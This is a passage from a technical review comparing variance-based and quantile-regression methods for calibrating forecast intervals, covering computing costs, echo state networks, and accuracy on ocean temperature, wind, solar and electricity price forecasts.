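Because ζ is the same at every lead time, it changes short-range intervals proportionally more. If the half-width before the adjustment is 0.2 at one month and 1.0 at 36 months, a ζ of 0.3 multiplies the first by 2.5 and the second by 1.3. The total coverage over the window may be right while the early intervals are too wide and the late ones too narrow. Bonas and colleagues chose a constant because a separate correction for each lead time that still let the intervals widen with lead time would be considerably more complicated.

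Averaging over the windows can undo some of the calibration. Suppose four quiet windows each need a half-width of 0.5 and one turbulent window needs 2.0. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, the average half-width of 0.8 covers 99.8% of them in a quiet period and 57% in a turbulent one, or 91% on average over the same mix of periods. An adjustment based on the variance averages squares instead, which gives a half-width of 1.0 and an average coverage of 93%.

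The latest of the five calibration windows covers the last 36 months before the test. Bonas and colleagues chose the network's settings, such as its depth and number of hidden units, to minimize the squared error over those same months. The errors in that window are therefore probably smaller than they would be in a real forecast, which probably makes the final intervals a little too narrow.

### Coverage on simulated and observed ocean temperatures

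The test quantity is the Niño 3.4 index, the average departure from normal sea surface temperature in a region of the central Pacific. An El Niño is declared when the index stays above 0.5 °C for three months, and a La Niña when it stays below −0.5 °C.

Bonas and colleagues ran two tests. The first used 30 runs of the Japanese climate model MIROC6, with ten calibration windows per run. The runs differ only in small changes to the atmosphere in 1850. The second test used observed temperatures from January 2016 to December 2018, with the five windows described above. For both tests, they chose periods with a clear, sharp transition between warm and cold phases. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

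| Method | 30 climate-model runs | Observed temperatures | Hits in 36 observed months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 68.1 (20.8) | 61.1 | 22 |
| Monotone spline | 99.1 (2.4) | 77.8 | 28 |
| Quantile curves with ζ | 95.8 (7.7) | 91.7 | 33 |

The result for the climate model is stronger. If the runs are independent, the quantile method's average has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so 95.8% is consistent with perfect calibration. The spline's average has a standard error of 0.4 points and is clearly too high.

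Coverage in a single run is much less dependable. With a mean of 95.8% and a standard deviation of 7.7 points, many runs must have had coverage at or near 100% while a few fell far below 95%. This standard deviation is about twice what perfect intervals would give over 36 independent months. They would give about 7.7 points over only eight independent months, so 36 consecutive months may contain about as much information about coverage as eight independent ones.

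This makes the observed test hard to interpret. The two calibration methods differ by five hits, which could easily come from a single episode of five neighbouring months when the temperature stayed just outside the narrower interval. For a perfect method with eight independent outcomes, about 33 hits would be unremarkable, and 28 or fewer would occur about 6% of the time. The observations therefore give some evidence that the spline's intervals were too narrow, but they can't establish that the quantile method would do better over the next three years.

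The spline's intervals are also too wide for the climate model and too narrow for the observations. Having only five windows explains part of the shortfall, since normal intervals based on five independent errors cover 88% on average. A test period chosen for its sharp transition probably explains some of the rest.

The comparison table includes coverage but not interval widths, so it is not enough to judge which method is better. If the errors are normal, the coverage figures imply that the quantile intervals were about a fifth narrower than the spline's for the climate model and about two-fifths wider for the observations. The quantile method therefore probably did not just widen every interval, but a forecaster would need the widths or the interval scores to know whether it widened them at the right lead times.

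The table also has no run times and no row for a monotone spline with its own ζ. The missing row matters most for choosing between the methods, because the quantile method has a final step that adjusts the coverage directly and the spline doesn't. Some or all of the improvement may come from that step, which a forecaster could add to a variance adjustment with almost no extra work.

Even well-calibrated intervals would be wide here. The network's mean squared error on the observed index was 0.62, so if the errors are normal and average zero, a calibrated 95% interval extends about 1.5 °C on either side of the forecast. Such an interval lies entirely above the El Niño threshold only when the forecast exceeds 2 °C.

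### A Bayesian echo state network for quantiles

A forecaster can make a network estimate quantiles directly instead of correcting its errors afterwards. Only the output layer of an echo state network is fitted, so this means replacing that layer's ridge regression with quantile regression. The quantile deep echo state network, which statisticians developed in 2026, uses Bayesian quantile regression, which gives a probability distribution for the coefficients instead of a single estimate.

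The network's hidden states and recent inputs serve as the predictors $x_t$ in a linear model for the q-quantile, $x_t^\top\beta$. A Bayesian model also needs a probability distribution for the outcomes, and the developers use the asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose density is

$$p(y_t\mid\beta,\sigma)=\frac{q(1-q)}{\sigma}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\rho_q(y_t-x_t^\top\beta)}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where σ sets the scale. The logarithm of this density is minus the check loss, divided by σ, plus terms without β. With σ fixed, the most probable coefficients are therefore those that minimize the check loss plus a penalty, and the penalty comes from the prior distribution of the coefficients. A normal prior corresponds to ridge. The developers do not believe that real outcomes follow this distribution; they use it because it leads to the right quantile. They also test an extended version with an extra parameter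 for its shape.

A deep network can have hundreds of hidden states, and most of them may be useless for a given quantile. The developers therefore prefer a prior called the regularized horseshoe, under which coefficient j is normal with mean 0 and variance

$$V_j=\frac{c^2\tau^2\ell_j^2}{c^2+\tau^2\ell_j^2}.$$

The global scale τ shrinks all the coefficients, the local scale $\ell_j$ lets individual ones avoid much of this shrinkage, and c limits how large those can become. With τ = 0.01 and c = 1, a coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.01 if its local scale is 1 and 0.71 if its local scale is 100. The prior shrinks weak coefficients heavily and strong ones only a little.

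To discourage crossing, the developers fit several levels together and put the same kind of prior on the difference between the coefficients at neighbouring levels. If the data contain no evidence that a hidden state affects the 90% and 95% quantiles differently, its two coefficients will be almost equal. When all of the coefficients except the intercepts agree, the two quantiles are a constant distance apart and cannot cross if their intercepts are in order. More generally, if every predictor lies between −1 and 1, two neighbouring quantiles cannot cross as long as

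$$\alpha_{q_2}-\alpha_{q_1}\ \ge\ \sum_j|\beta_{q_2,j}-\beta_{q_1,j}|,$$

where α is the intercept. An intercept gap of 0.3 is enough if two coefficients differ by 0.1 each and the rest are equal. The prior makes this condition more likely to hold but does not enforce it, so the developers still apply isotonic projection at the end.

They compared joint and separate fits on eight kinds of simulated data, with 500 observations for fitting, seven quantile levels from 5% to 95%, and 990 test forecasts for each kind. With the asymmetric Laplace distribution, only 25 of the 47,520 neighbouring pairs of average quantile forecasts crossed when the levels were fitted separately, and one crossed when they were fitted jointly. With the extended distribution, none crossed under either method. Crossing was more common in individual draws of the coefficients, where joint fitting reduced it from 1.4% to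 0.35% of pairs with the asymmetric Laplace distribution and from 3.4% to 1.5% with the extended one.

Joint fitting did not make the forecasts measurably more accurate. The score was the check loss summed over the seven quantile levels, weighted by their spacing. The joint fit scored lower in nine of 16 comparisons, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero in all 16. For data with normal noise and the asymmetric Laplace distribution, the scores were 0.3101 and 0.3108. For data whose behaviour changed abruptly, the joint fit scored 0.4369 and the separate fits 0.4311. Since sorting or projection removes all the crossings, a forecaster who only needs quantiles that don't cross has little reason to prefer the joint model.

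The simulation is also a limited test of long lead times. The coefficients stayed fixed over the test period, but the network received each new outcome as soon as it was known. A forecaster looking 36 months ahead does not have those outcomes and must feed simulated values back into the network.

A test on river flow came closer to that situation. The developers corrected forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System, a European ensemble system, for one gauge over the 28 days from 25 December 2022. The corrected nominal 90% intervals contained the observed flow on 10 of the 28 days (35.7%), while the raw ensemble's contained it on none. The interval score fell from 25.2 to 10.8. The corrected intervals were still far from calibrated, even though some of the weather inputs included observations made after the forecast date. The same model's intervals had covered 90.6% of the 12,495 days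 used for fitting, so good coverage on the fitting data did not carry over to the test period. However, 28 consecutive days from one starting point are even weaker evidence than 36 months of ocean temperatures.

On electricity prices in 38 European regions, the new model's average check loss was 3% lower than that of PriceFM, a neural network pretrained on European price data. In the regions and periods with results by lead time, the new model was worse over the first six hours of the day and better on average over the remaining eighteen. Its quantiles crossed in 2.6% of cases and PriceFM's never did. The new model received the actual demand and solar and wind generation for the hours it was forecasting, so it would probably be less accurate in live use.

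The developers provide two algorithms. The first, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws a long series of coefficient values whose frequencies approach the desired distribution. In the joint simulations, it ran eight chains per model, each with 8,000 to 48,000 iterations. For seven levels and 500 observations, each iteration of a joint fit must update at least 3,500 auxiliary variables and all the coefficients. Even so, the scores met the developers' convergence standards in only 21 of 32 cases.

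The second algorithm, variational Bayes, searches a simpler family of distributions for the best approximation and stops when the approximation no longer improves. The developers use it when they have to fit the model many times, as in a set of 1,600 simulated fits, and also used it for the river. The approximation appears to reduce accuracy. In nine simulated settings with the extended distribution and one quantile at a time, the forecasts' check loss was 1% to 8% higher with variational Bayes than with Markov chain Monte Carlo. But the developers chose the network's settings separately for each result, so the algorithm may not account for the whole difference.

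## What each method costs to compute

Both calibration methods start from past forecast errors, and making the forecasts behind those errors often takes the most computing time. Adjusting the variance then takes one pass over the errors. Penalized quantile regression requires solving an optimization problem for every bound, usually many times to choose the penalty. This may add a few seconds or several days, depending on the number of series, the solver and how often the forecaster repeats the work.

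### The cost both methods share

Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024) timed the forecasts and the calibration separately in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*. They forecast hourly prices over a 4.5-year test period on a server with a 64-core processor. Their point forecasts came from a linear model with about 250 predictors, which they refitted every day for each hour of the day. They used four lengths of history and five runs for each, so each day required 24 × 4 × 5 = 480 fits, each with its own cross-validation.

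In Lipiecki and colleagues' study, the point forecasts took 2.5 to 3 hours to compute. Turning them into 99 quantiles for every hour took 10 to 15 minutes with quantile regression and 10 to 15 seconds with conformal prediction, which sets the bounds from the quantiles of past absolute errors. They also tried normal intervals with an estimated standard deviation. They give no time for these, but a standard deviation is no harder to compute than a quantile.

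Quantile regression added 6% to 10% to the time for the point forecasts, and conformal prediction added less than 0.2%. But this quantile regression used only one predictor (the average of four point forecasts) and no penalty. In Lipiecki and Uniejewski's laptop timings, the lasso with 25 predictors took 60 times as long as regression on one averaged forecast. If the same ratio held on the server, calibration would take 10 to 15 hours, several times as long as the point forecasts.

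In live use, the computation that the methods share can almost disappear, because a forecaster who has stored every forecast issued over the past year already has the errors. It is needed again when the model changes, since the old model's errors may be a poor guide to the new model's. For the price model, replaying the 182 days that the longest calibration window needs would take 17 to 20 minutes.

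Quantile methods also tend to need more past forecasts than variance adjustment, so producing those forecasts can take longer. A forecaster can get a rough standard deviation from five errors. Without assuming a distribution or smoothing across lead times, the forecaster needs 39 independent errors for the range from the smallest to the largest to have a 95% probability of containing a new one. If each calibration window takes an hour to forecast, the 34 additional windows take 34 hours, which may be far longer than the calibration itself takes.

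### One pass or thousands of fits

A computer can update a standard deviation as each error arrives. If $m_n$ is the mean of the first n errors and $S_n$ is the sum of their squared distances from that mean, then

$$m_n=m_{n-1}+\frac{R_n-m_{n-1}}{n},\qquad S_n=S_{n-1}+(R_n-m_{n-1})(R_n-m_n),\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{S_n}{n-1}}.$$

For errors of 1, 3 and 5, the mean goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and the sum of squared deviations from 0 to 2 to 8, so the standard deviation is √(8/2) = 2. The forecaster can discard each new error after a few arithmetic operations, and has to keep only n, the mean and the sum in memory for each series and lead time. Smoothing the standard deviations over lead times adds one small spline fit per series.

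Quantile regression has no such update. Each fit needs the whole window of predictors and outcomes, and the number of fits is

$$\text{series}\times\text{lead times}\times\text{levels}\times(\text{values of }\lambda\times\text{folds}+1)\times\text{refits}.$$

Penalized quantile regression needs one fit for each combination of λ value and cross-validation fold (a block of data held out in turn), plus a final fit with the chosen λ. With ten values of λ and five folds, that makes 51 fits for each bound at each lead time. For a single series with 36 lead times and two bounds, one round of calibration therefore takes 36 × 2 × 51 = 3,672 fits. The variance method needs 36 standard deviations, one for each lead time.

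Some variance methods are slower. The GARCH correction described earlier takes about two seconds per fit, far longer than a small quantile regression.

### How the solvers work

The classic solver for quantile regression is the simplex algorithm. With k coefficients, it starts from a surface that passes through k of the past outcomes, then keeps swapping one of those outcomes for another as long as the loss falls. With an intercept and one predictor, this means moving a line from one pair of points to another. Each swap takes little computation, but larger samples need more swaps.

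Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2019), in *Fast algorithms for the quantile regression process*, report that the computation grows with the square of the number of observations n, and that the simplex algorithm does extremely well on problems of moderate size.

Interior-point solvers approach the solution from inside the region that the constraints allow. A barrier term makes points near the edge costly, and the solver weakens it as it closes in on the solution. Every step is about as much work as a weighted least-squares fit. The total work grows as

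$$n\,k^3\log^2 n.$$

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 observations therefore multiplies the computation by about 18, compared with 100 for the simplex algorithm. Doubling the number of coefficients multiplies the computation by eight, so a forecaster with many predictors has a second reason to drop the useless ones.

Another shortcut works because most outcomes affect the solution only through which side of the surface they are on. If an outcome moves from 5 above the surface to 500 above it, the fit stays the same. The solver can guess which outcomes are clearly above or below the surface, merge each group into a single artificial observation, and solve the smaller problem. It then checks the guesses and repeats the fit if any were wrong.

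With $n$ = 50,000 observations and $k$ = 20 coefficients, the standard settings start from a sample of $(kn)^{2/3}$ = 10,000 observations and keep about 8,000 in the main fit. The electricity studies have 364 days and 26 coefficients. For them, the formula gives a sample of 447, which is more than the 364 available, so the shortcut is useful only for much longer records.

Another approach is to round off the kink in the check loss, so that the solver can follow its slope downhill. He, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference*, do this in an R package called conquer. They replace the loss at each error u with an average of the check loss over nearby values. If the average gives equal weight to all values within a distance h, the loss for |u| ≤ h becomes

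$$\frac{u^2}{4h}+\Big(q-\frac12\Big)u+\frac h4,$$

and it is unchanged elsewhere. Each downhill step takes one pass through the data, with work proportional to nk. The solver also does not have to set up a linear program.

He and colleagues wanted a method for data such as monthly returns on US shares, with 920 predictors and 2 million observations in the training half. The predictors alone take up about 15 gigabytes, and the researchers warn that the interior-point solver in R may run out of memory on a personal computer.

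The rounding slightly changes the answer. With equal weights, the method fits the quantile of the outcome plus random noise between −h and h. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 and h = 0.5, the 97.5% quantile becomes 2.04 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 4% too wide. A smaller h reduces this bias but makes the slope change more abruptly, which can slow the solver. He and colleagues shrink h as the sample grows.

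Rounding also makes coordinate descent possible. This method changes one coefficient at a time, which suits the lasso because most coefficients stay at zero and need little work. With the original check loss, however, it can stop in the wrong place. Suppose the forecaster is fitting a median and the loss is proportional to

$$3|a-b|+|a+b-2|.$$

At a = b = 0 this equals 2. Changing either coefficient alone makes it larger, so coordinate descent stops there, even though changing both to 1 would reduce it to zero. Coordinate descent doesn't get stuck this way when the loss is smooth. The kinks in the lasso penalty don't cause the problem either, because each involves only one coefficient. The R package hqreg uses coordinate descent with a smoothed loss for penalized quantile regression.

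### Published running times

Lipiecki and Uniejewski's lasso took 600 seconds to produce one day of price forecasts on one thread of an Apple M2 Pro. The day required 24 hours × 99 quantile levels × 20 values of λ = 47,520 fits, so each fit took about 13 milliseconds with 364 observations and 25 predictors. With one predictor and no penalty, a fit took about 4 milliseconds.

Historical simulation, which uses plain quantiles of past errors, took 1 millisecond for the whole day. The lasso took ten minutes, or 600,000 times as long. That is fast enough for one electricity market, where the forecaster has until the next day's auction. But it would be a problem for a researcher replaying five years of forecasts, which would take nearly two weeks on one thread.

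The server times for the 4.5-year test are consistent with these figures. With four calibration windows, Lipiecki and colleagues needed 15.7 million quantile regressions. If all 64 cores were busy for the whole 10 to 15 minutes, each fit took 2.5 to 3.7 milliseconds. These fits also had one predictor, with windows of 28 to 182 days.

Computing a year of hourly forecasts with nine quantiles each takes up to a few minutes in the *PostForecasts.jl* package, according to Lipiecki and Weron (2025). They describe quantile regression as the package's most computationally demanding method and conformal prediction as almost instantaneous.

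Fits with smooth curves take seconds instead of milliseconds. Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues (2017) wrote the R package qgam to forecast electricity demand, and describe it in *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression*. The package models each quantile as a sum of smooth functions of the predictors and, like conquer, uses a rounded check loss. It automatically adjusts the strengths of all the smoothing penalties together, using the slope of a single criterion. With three smooth curves, a grid search over ten strengths for each would have 1,000 combinations, or 5,000 fits with five-fold cross-validation.

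The package must also set the weight of the loss relative to the penalties. Fasiolo and colleagues call this step calibration, but it concerns the uncertainty band around the estimated quantile curve, not the coverage of future outcomes. They do it either with an analytic formula or by bootstrapping, which refits the model to 100 resampled data sets. The table gives the times on a 2.5 GHz Intel processor, for simulated data with three predictors. The last column gives the time to choose the number of steps in boosting, a competing method that builds the curves in many small steps.

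| Level | Observations | Analytic | Bootstrap | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000 | 1.4 s | 13 s | 134 s |
| Median | 10,000 | 11 s | 126 s | 150 s |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3.5 s | 45 s | 0.6 h |
| 1% | 10,000 | 20 s | 350 s | 0.5 h |

Calibration at the 1% level took about 2 to 3.5 times as long as at the median. For boosting, it took 12 to 16 times as long. Running times at the median can therefore underestimate how long an interval's bounds take to compute.

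The bootstrap took 9 to 18 times as long as the formula, but its quantile estimates were no more accurate. At the 1% level with 1,000 observations, the average error was 0.273 with the bootstrap and 0.274 with the formula. The bootstrap gave better uncertainty bands for the curves in large samples, but a forecaster who only needs the quantiles can use the formula.

Before fitting any quantiles, qgam fits a normal model in which the mean, and if necessary the variance, depends on the predictors. Fasiolo and colleagues describe the computation for this step as negligible compared with the rest. A forecaster could stop there and use the fitted variance to set the interval, so the variance method needs much less computation even with smooth curves.

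Kernel quantile regression takes even more computation. It predicts each quantile from the similarity between the current situation and every past one, so it has as many coefficients as observations. A year of hourly data has 8,760 observations and 77 million pairs to compare. *Scalable Kernel Quantile Regression* (2025) reports times for such data from the Swiss and German energy systems, at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. Its new solver took 7 to 12 minutes per level, and the specialized package fastkqr took 42 to 63 minutes.

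The commercial solver Gurobi took 59 to 75 minutes. Its times for one country and year agree to within a second at all three levels, so they may be averages or time limits instead of separate measurements.

### Wind forecasts for all of Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia plans to install 16 gigawatts of wind power, which will require forecasts a few hours ahead. Every hour, *Modeling High-Resolution Spatio-Temporal Wind with Deep Echo State Networks* forecasts wind speed one, two and three hours ahead at 53,333 locations. The data come from a weather model that simulated every hour from 2013 to 2016 on a 6-kilometre grid. An echo state network forecasts wind speed at 3,173 representative locations, and a spatial model extends those forecasts to the rest.

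Even the network takes a lot of computation to keep up to date. On a machine with 40 processor cores and four graphics processors, refitting the output weights every 70 hours took about an hour. The researchers considered this the limit for a system that issues hourly forecasts, and they refitted every 75 hours in the tests.

One paper calibrates its forecasts by adjusting the variance separately at each location and lead time, assuming normal errors. It mentions penalized quantile regression as a more general alternative, but the additional computation "was deemed excessive". The main text gives no running time or number of fits to support this.

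The median coverage of the nominal 95% intervals across locations was 94.9% one hour ahead, 94.6% at two hours and 94.0% at three. These figures depend on both the standard deviations and a blend of two estimates of how errors vary and move together across locations, one taken from the errors and one from the spatial model. The researchers chose the blend that brought the median coverage closest to 95%. Coverage was 97.7%, 98.8% and 99.2% with the estimate from the errors alone, and 76.5%, 80.0% and 83.4% with the spatial model alone.

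An interval at a single location depends only on the variance there, so for these intervals the blend adjusts the width. Also, as the paper describes the procedure, the errors used for calibration and the outcomes used to measure coverage both come from 2016. The close match to 95% is therefore weak evidence about coverage in another year.

The standard deviations take little computation even at this scale. A processor core that handles a billion simple operations per second can process all 53,333 × 3 × 8,757 = 1.4 billion errors in a few seconds. Correlations take about 27,000 times as much work, because a full covariance matrix for 53,333 locations has 1.4 billion distinct entries at each lead time, and computing each one from the errors takes 8,757 multiplications. The researchers considered intervals for the average over the whole country infeasible and worked with squares up to one degree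 wide, which hold about 320 locations.

To illustrate how long penalized quantile regression might have taken, we assume the forecaster fits three quantile levels (the two bounds and the median), with ten values of λ and five folds. Fitting all three lead times together would require 53,333 × 3 × 10 × 5 = 8 million fits, not counting the final ones. At 10 milliseconds per fit, which is assumed rather than measured, they would take 22 hours on one core or 33 minutes on 40. Fitting each lead time separately would require 24 million fits, taking 67 hours on one core or 100 minutes on 40.

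Ten milliseconds per fit is also optimistic for this much data, because the 13 milliseconds for the electricity prices was for only 364 observations. If the work grows at the interior-point rate and the number of predictors stays the same, a fit with 8,757 observations takes 57 times as long, or about 0.7 seconds. The 24 million fits would then take about 200 days on one core and five days on 40. qgam takes roughly 20 seconds to fit 10,000 observations at the 1% level. At 20 seconds per bound, fitting both bounds at every location and lead time would take 74 days on one core and almost two days on 40.

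The forecaster can update the forecasts every hour without repeating the calibration, because one more hour adds a single error to the 8,757 at each location and lead time, which hardly moves a quantile. At the optimistic 33 minutes per calibration, repeating it weekly would use 0.3% of the machine's time, while repeating it hourly would use more than half. If each calibration took five days, even a weekly schedule would be impractical.

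The paper credits the quantile approach to Bonas and colleagues and to an earlier study of the same Saudi data, *Forecasting High-Frequency Spatio-Temporal Wind Power with Dimensionally Reduced Echo State Networks* (Huang, Castruccio and Genton, 2021). But the earlier study used a much simpler method, with no regression, penalty or λ. Huang and colleagues trained the network on 2013 and 2014, forecast 2015, and took the plain quantiles of the errors at each location, which they then added to the forecasts for 2016.

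The 95% intervals covered an average of 94.8%, 94.6% and 94.6% of outcomes at the three lead times across the 3,173 representative locations. Coverage of the 80% and 60% intervals was within 0.7 percentage points of nominal. Huang and colleagues set the widths using one year's errors and tested them on the next year's, so these results are better evidence of calibration than the later study's.

Computing plain quantiles requires sorting the errors, which takes about 115,000 comparisons for 8,760 errors. Doing this for every location and lead time takes about 18 billion comparisons, or seconds to minutes on one core. The forecaster can therefore drop the normal assumption with little extra computation when there are thousands of errors at each lead time. If the errors were independent and normal, the standard error of the 97.5% quantile would be 1.5% of the interval's half-width. Hourly errors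 are not independent, so the true standard error is larger, but a year of data should still be plenty.

A penalized curve over lead times would add little here, because each of the three lead times already has 8,757 errors. Quantile regression could help if its predictors included something that changes the spread of the errors, such as the forecast wind speed. For the hour of the day, however, the forecaster could sort the errors at each lead time into 24 groups of about 365 and take plain quantiles in each group.

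### Ways to reduce the cost

The number of fits is a product, so reducing any factor reduces the total in the same proportion. The table continues the Saudi example, with three levels and the optimistic estimate of 10 milliseconds per fit.

| Design | Fits | One core | 40 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every location and lead time, 10 values of λ, 5 folds | 24 million | 67 hours | 100 minutes |
| Same, but λ chosen without folds | 4.8 million | 13 hours | 20 minutes |
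| Same, with λ fixed | 480,000 | 80 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 3,173 locations, with λ fixed | 29,000 | 5 minutes | 7 seconds |

The easiest way to reduce computation is to simplify the choice of λ. Choosing it with an information criterion such as the BIC avoids fitting the model on each cross-validation fold, and fixing λ in advance also avoids fitting it for each value in a grid. *Models*, in the PostForecasts.jl documentation, describes both options. By default, the package tries five values of λ and uses the BIC to choose one for each quantile level every time it refits the model, but the user can supply a single value instead. A forecaster could choose λ carefully on a sample of a few hundred locations and then use it everywhere, if the predictors and outcomes have similar scales across locations.

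Refitting less often is just as simple. The package refits before every forecast by default, so refitting weekly would cut the computation for daily forecasts by a factor of seven. With a 364-day window, the fit would miss at most the six latest days, which seldom matters unless the errors have suddenly changed. A forecaster can keep checking coverage between refits, which takes almost no computation, and refit early if coverage drops.

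Calibrating fewer series can save much more computing time. For the tropical Pacific, Bonas and colleagues calibrated 20 components instead of every point on the map. The full search over λ for 20 components in Saudi Arabia would take 9,000 fits, or 90 seconds on one core at 10 milliseconds each. But wind varies sharply between mountains and plains, and 20 components might miss much of this variation. The forecaster would then have to add the missing variation back to the intervals.

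Converting forecasts for components back to forecasts for locations is also harder with quantiles than with variances. If a location's error is the sum of two independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the variances add up to 2 and the 97.5% quantile is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77. Adding the two 97.5% quantiles gives 3.92, which makes the interval far too wide. A forecaster with calibrated quantiles for each component generally has to draw many random values from the components' distributions, combine them at every location and take the quantiles of the results. This takes more time and requires an assumption about how the components depend on each other.

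Fitting all K lead times together replaces K fits with one, but that fit has K times as many observations. The total work is about the same with an interior-point solver and can grow with the simplex algorithm. The 8 million pooled fits in the Saudi illustration would probably take about as long as the 24 million separate ones, because each pooled fit has three times the data. Pooling does save time when each lead time has only a few errors, because setting up a tiny problem can take longer than solving it.

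Warm starts reduce the time per fit by beginning from the solution to a similar problem, such as the same regression with a slightly larger λ or the regression on yesterday's window. When a 364-day window moves forward by a day, 363 of its outcomes stay the same, and most of them will remain on the same side of the bound.

Chernozhukov and colleagues use the fit at one quantile level to guess which outcomes lie above and below the fit at the next. For 99 levels, 20 predictors and 50,000 observations, their method was 30 times faster than the standard command in the statistics program Stata, and it gives exactly the same solution. The speedup depends on having many closely spaced levels, so a forecaster who needs only the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles cannot use one to guess the other and would have to rely on fits from neighbouring windows or values of λ.

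A faster version replaces each new optimization with a single correction to the previous coefficients. This cut the time by almost another factor of four, but the result only approximates the exact solution. The theory behind it also excludes the far tails. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for when normal approximations work, which is to stay at least 15k/n away from levels 0 and 1, where k is the number of coefficients and n the number of observations. For a 2.5% bound with 26 coefficients, this requires 15,600 observations. A forecaster with a 364-day window has far fewer and should solve the problem exactly.

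The fits for different series, levels and lead times do not depend on each other, so the forecaster can run them in parallel. This shortens the wait but does not reduce total processor time, and it can interfere with warm starts, which need one solution before the next fit begins. A forecaster with thousands of series can run fits in parallel and still use warm starts by giving each core its own series and fitting the values of λ in order within each one.

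## Accuracy compared on weather and electricity forecasts

The extra computation is worthwhile only if it gives better intervals. Several research groups have tested whether it does by calibrating the same forecasts with quantile regression and with a parametric method, usually one based on the normal distribution. Quantile regression was slightly more accurate for solar power and electricity prices, but no better for economic growth. Most of these tests used quantile regression without a penalty, so they provide little evidence about the penalty's effect.

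### What the continuous ranked probability score measures

Most of the studies rank methods by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the usual criterion for fitting EMOS. Besides the two formulas given earlier, it has a third that is easier to interpret:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,E|X-X'|,$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution F, and y is the outcome. Lower is better, and the score has the same unit as the outcome. For a normal forecast with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, an outcome of 60 gives a CRPS of 6.0. A point forecast of 50 has no spread, so the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error, 10.

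Researchers often split the average score into three parts:

$$\text{CRPS}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. Resolution is the improvement from telling different situations apart. Reliability is the loss from poor calibration, so a lower value is better, despite its name.

The tails contribute little to the CRPS, so forecasts with similar scores can have very different intervals. For example, if the errors are normal and the forecast standard deviation is 20% too small, the expected CRPS is only 1.1% above its minimum. However, the nominal 95% intervals cover 88% of outcomes, and their expected interval score is 10% above its minimum.

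### Replacing the normal distribution

In *Added-value of ensemble prediction system on the quality of solar irradiance probabilistic forecasts*, Le Gal La Salle, Badosa and colleagues (2020) compared calibration methods and changed little else. They took day-ahead forecasts of three-hour average solar irradiance from the 51-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and calibrated them at six sites with different climates. They fitted each method to one year of data and tested it on the next.

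Their fullest quantile regression had two predictors, the ensemble's mean and variance, and no penalty. They compared it with two versions of EMOS that also used the ensemble's mean and spread. One used a normal distribution cut off at zero, and the other used a generalized extreme value distribution, which can be skewed. The table gives the CRPS in watts per square metre.

| Site | Raw ensemble | Quantile regression, mean only | Quantile regression, mean and variance | EMOS, normal | EMOS, skewed |
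|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 67.7 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Desert Rock, US | 29.4 | 27.9 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Saint-Pierre, Réunion | 59.4 | 52.7 | 51.4 | 52.0 | 50.8 |
| Palaiseau, France | 38.6 | 38.6 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Tiruvallur, India | 46.8 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| Langley, US | 40.0 | 38.0 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 35.7 |

With both predictors, quantile regression scored up to 2% lower than normal EMOS, and 1.2% lower on average. It scored only 0.3% lower on average than the skewed version, and did worse than that version in Hawaii and Saint-Pierre. A forecaster who picks a suitable distribution can therefore get most of the benefit without quantile regression. These differences are less than 1 watt per square metre over a single test year, so the methods could easily rank differently in another year.

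Quantile regression had a somewhat larger advantage on German electricity prices. Lipiecki and colleagues turned the same day-ahead point forecasts into distributions in several ways and tested them on 1,649 days. Their baseline was a normal distribution with an estimated standard deviation, and their quantile regression used one predictor and no penalty.

They also tried conformal prediction, which assumes symmetric but not necessarily normal errors, and isotonic distributional regression, which estimates the whole distribution of the price, assuming only that a higher point forecast never lowers any quantile. The table gives the CRPS for the first year and a half and for the whole test period.

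| Method | June 2019 – Dec 2020 | June 2019 – Dec 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 1.411 | 4.884 |
| Conformal prediction | 1.371 | 4.859 |
| Isotonic distributional regression | 1.422 | 4.848 |
| Quantile regression | 1.350 | 4.738 |
| Average of conformal and isotonic | 1.317 | 4.540 |
| Average of all three | 1.310 | 4.529 |

Quantile regression scored 4.3% lower than the normal baseline in the first period and 3.0% lower overall. Conformal prediction scored 2.8% lower in the first period but only 0.5% lower overall. Dropping the normal shape while keeping the intervals symmetric therefore helped little over the full period, which included the price turmoil after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Quantile regression also allows asymmetric intervals and lets their width change with the forecast price, which probably explains most of its additional gain. Some of the gain may also come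 from averaging each method's distributions over four calibration windows, which the paper does not describe for the normal baseline.

Combining methods helped more than choosing the best one. The average of all three distributions scored 7.3% lower than the normal baseline over the full period. The average without quantile regression was only 0.2% worse, which was not a significant difference. A forecaster who combines methods could therefore leave out quantile regression, the slowest of the three.

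Lipiecki and colleagues also list published scores for two neural networks that forecast the distribution directly. In the first period, the network with a normal distribution had a CRPS of 1.351, almost the same as quantile regression. The network with Johnson's SU distribution, which has extra parameters for skewness and heavy tails, scored 1.304. So a flexible enough parametric method can be more accurate than quantile regression, but these networks need far more computation. Even a simple deep network takes about 50 times as long to refit each day as the linear model used for the other results.

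### What happens at the bounds

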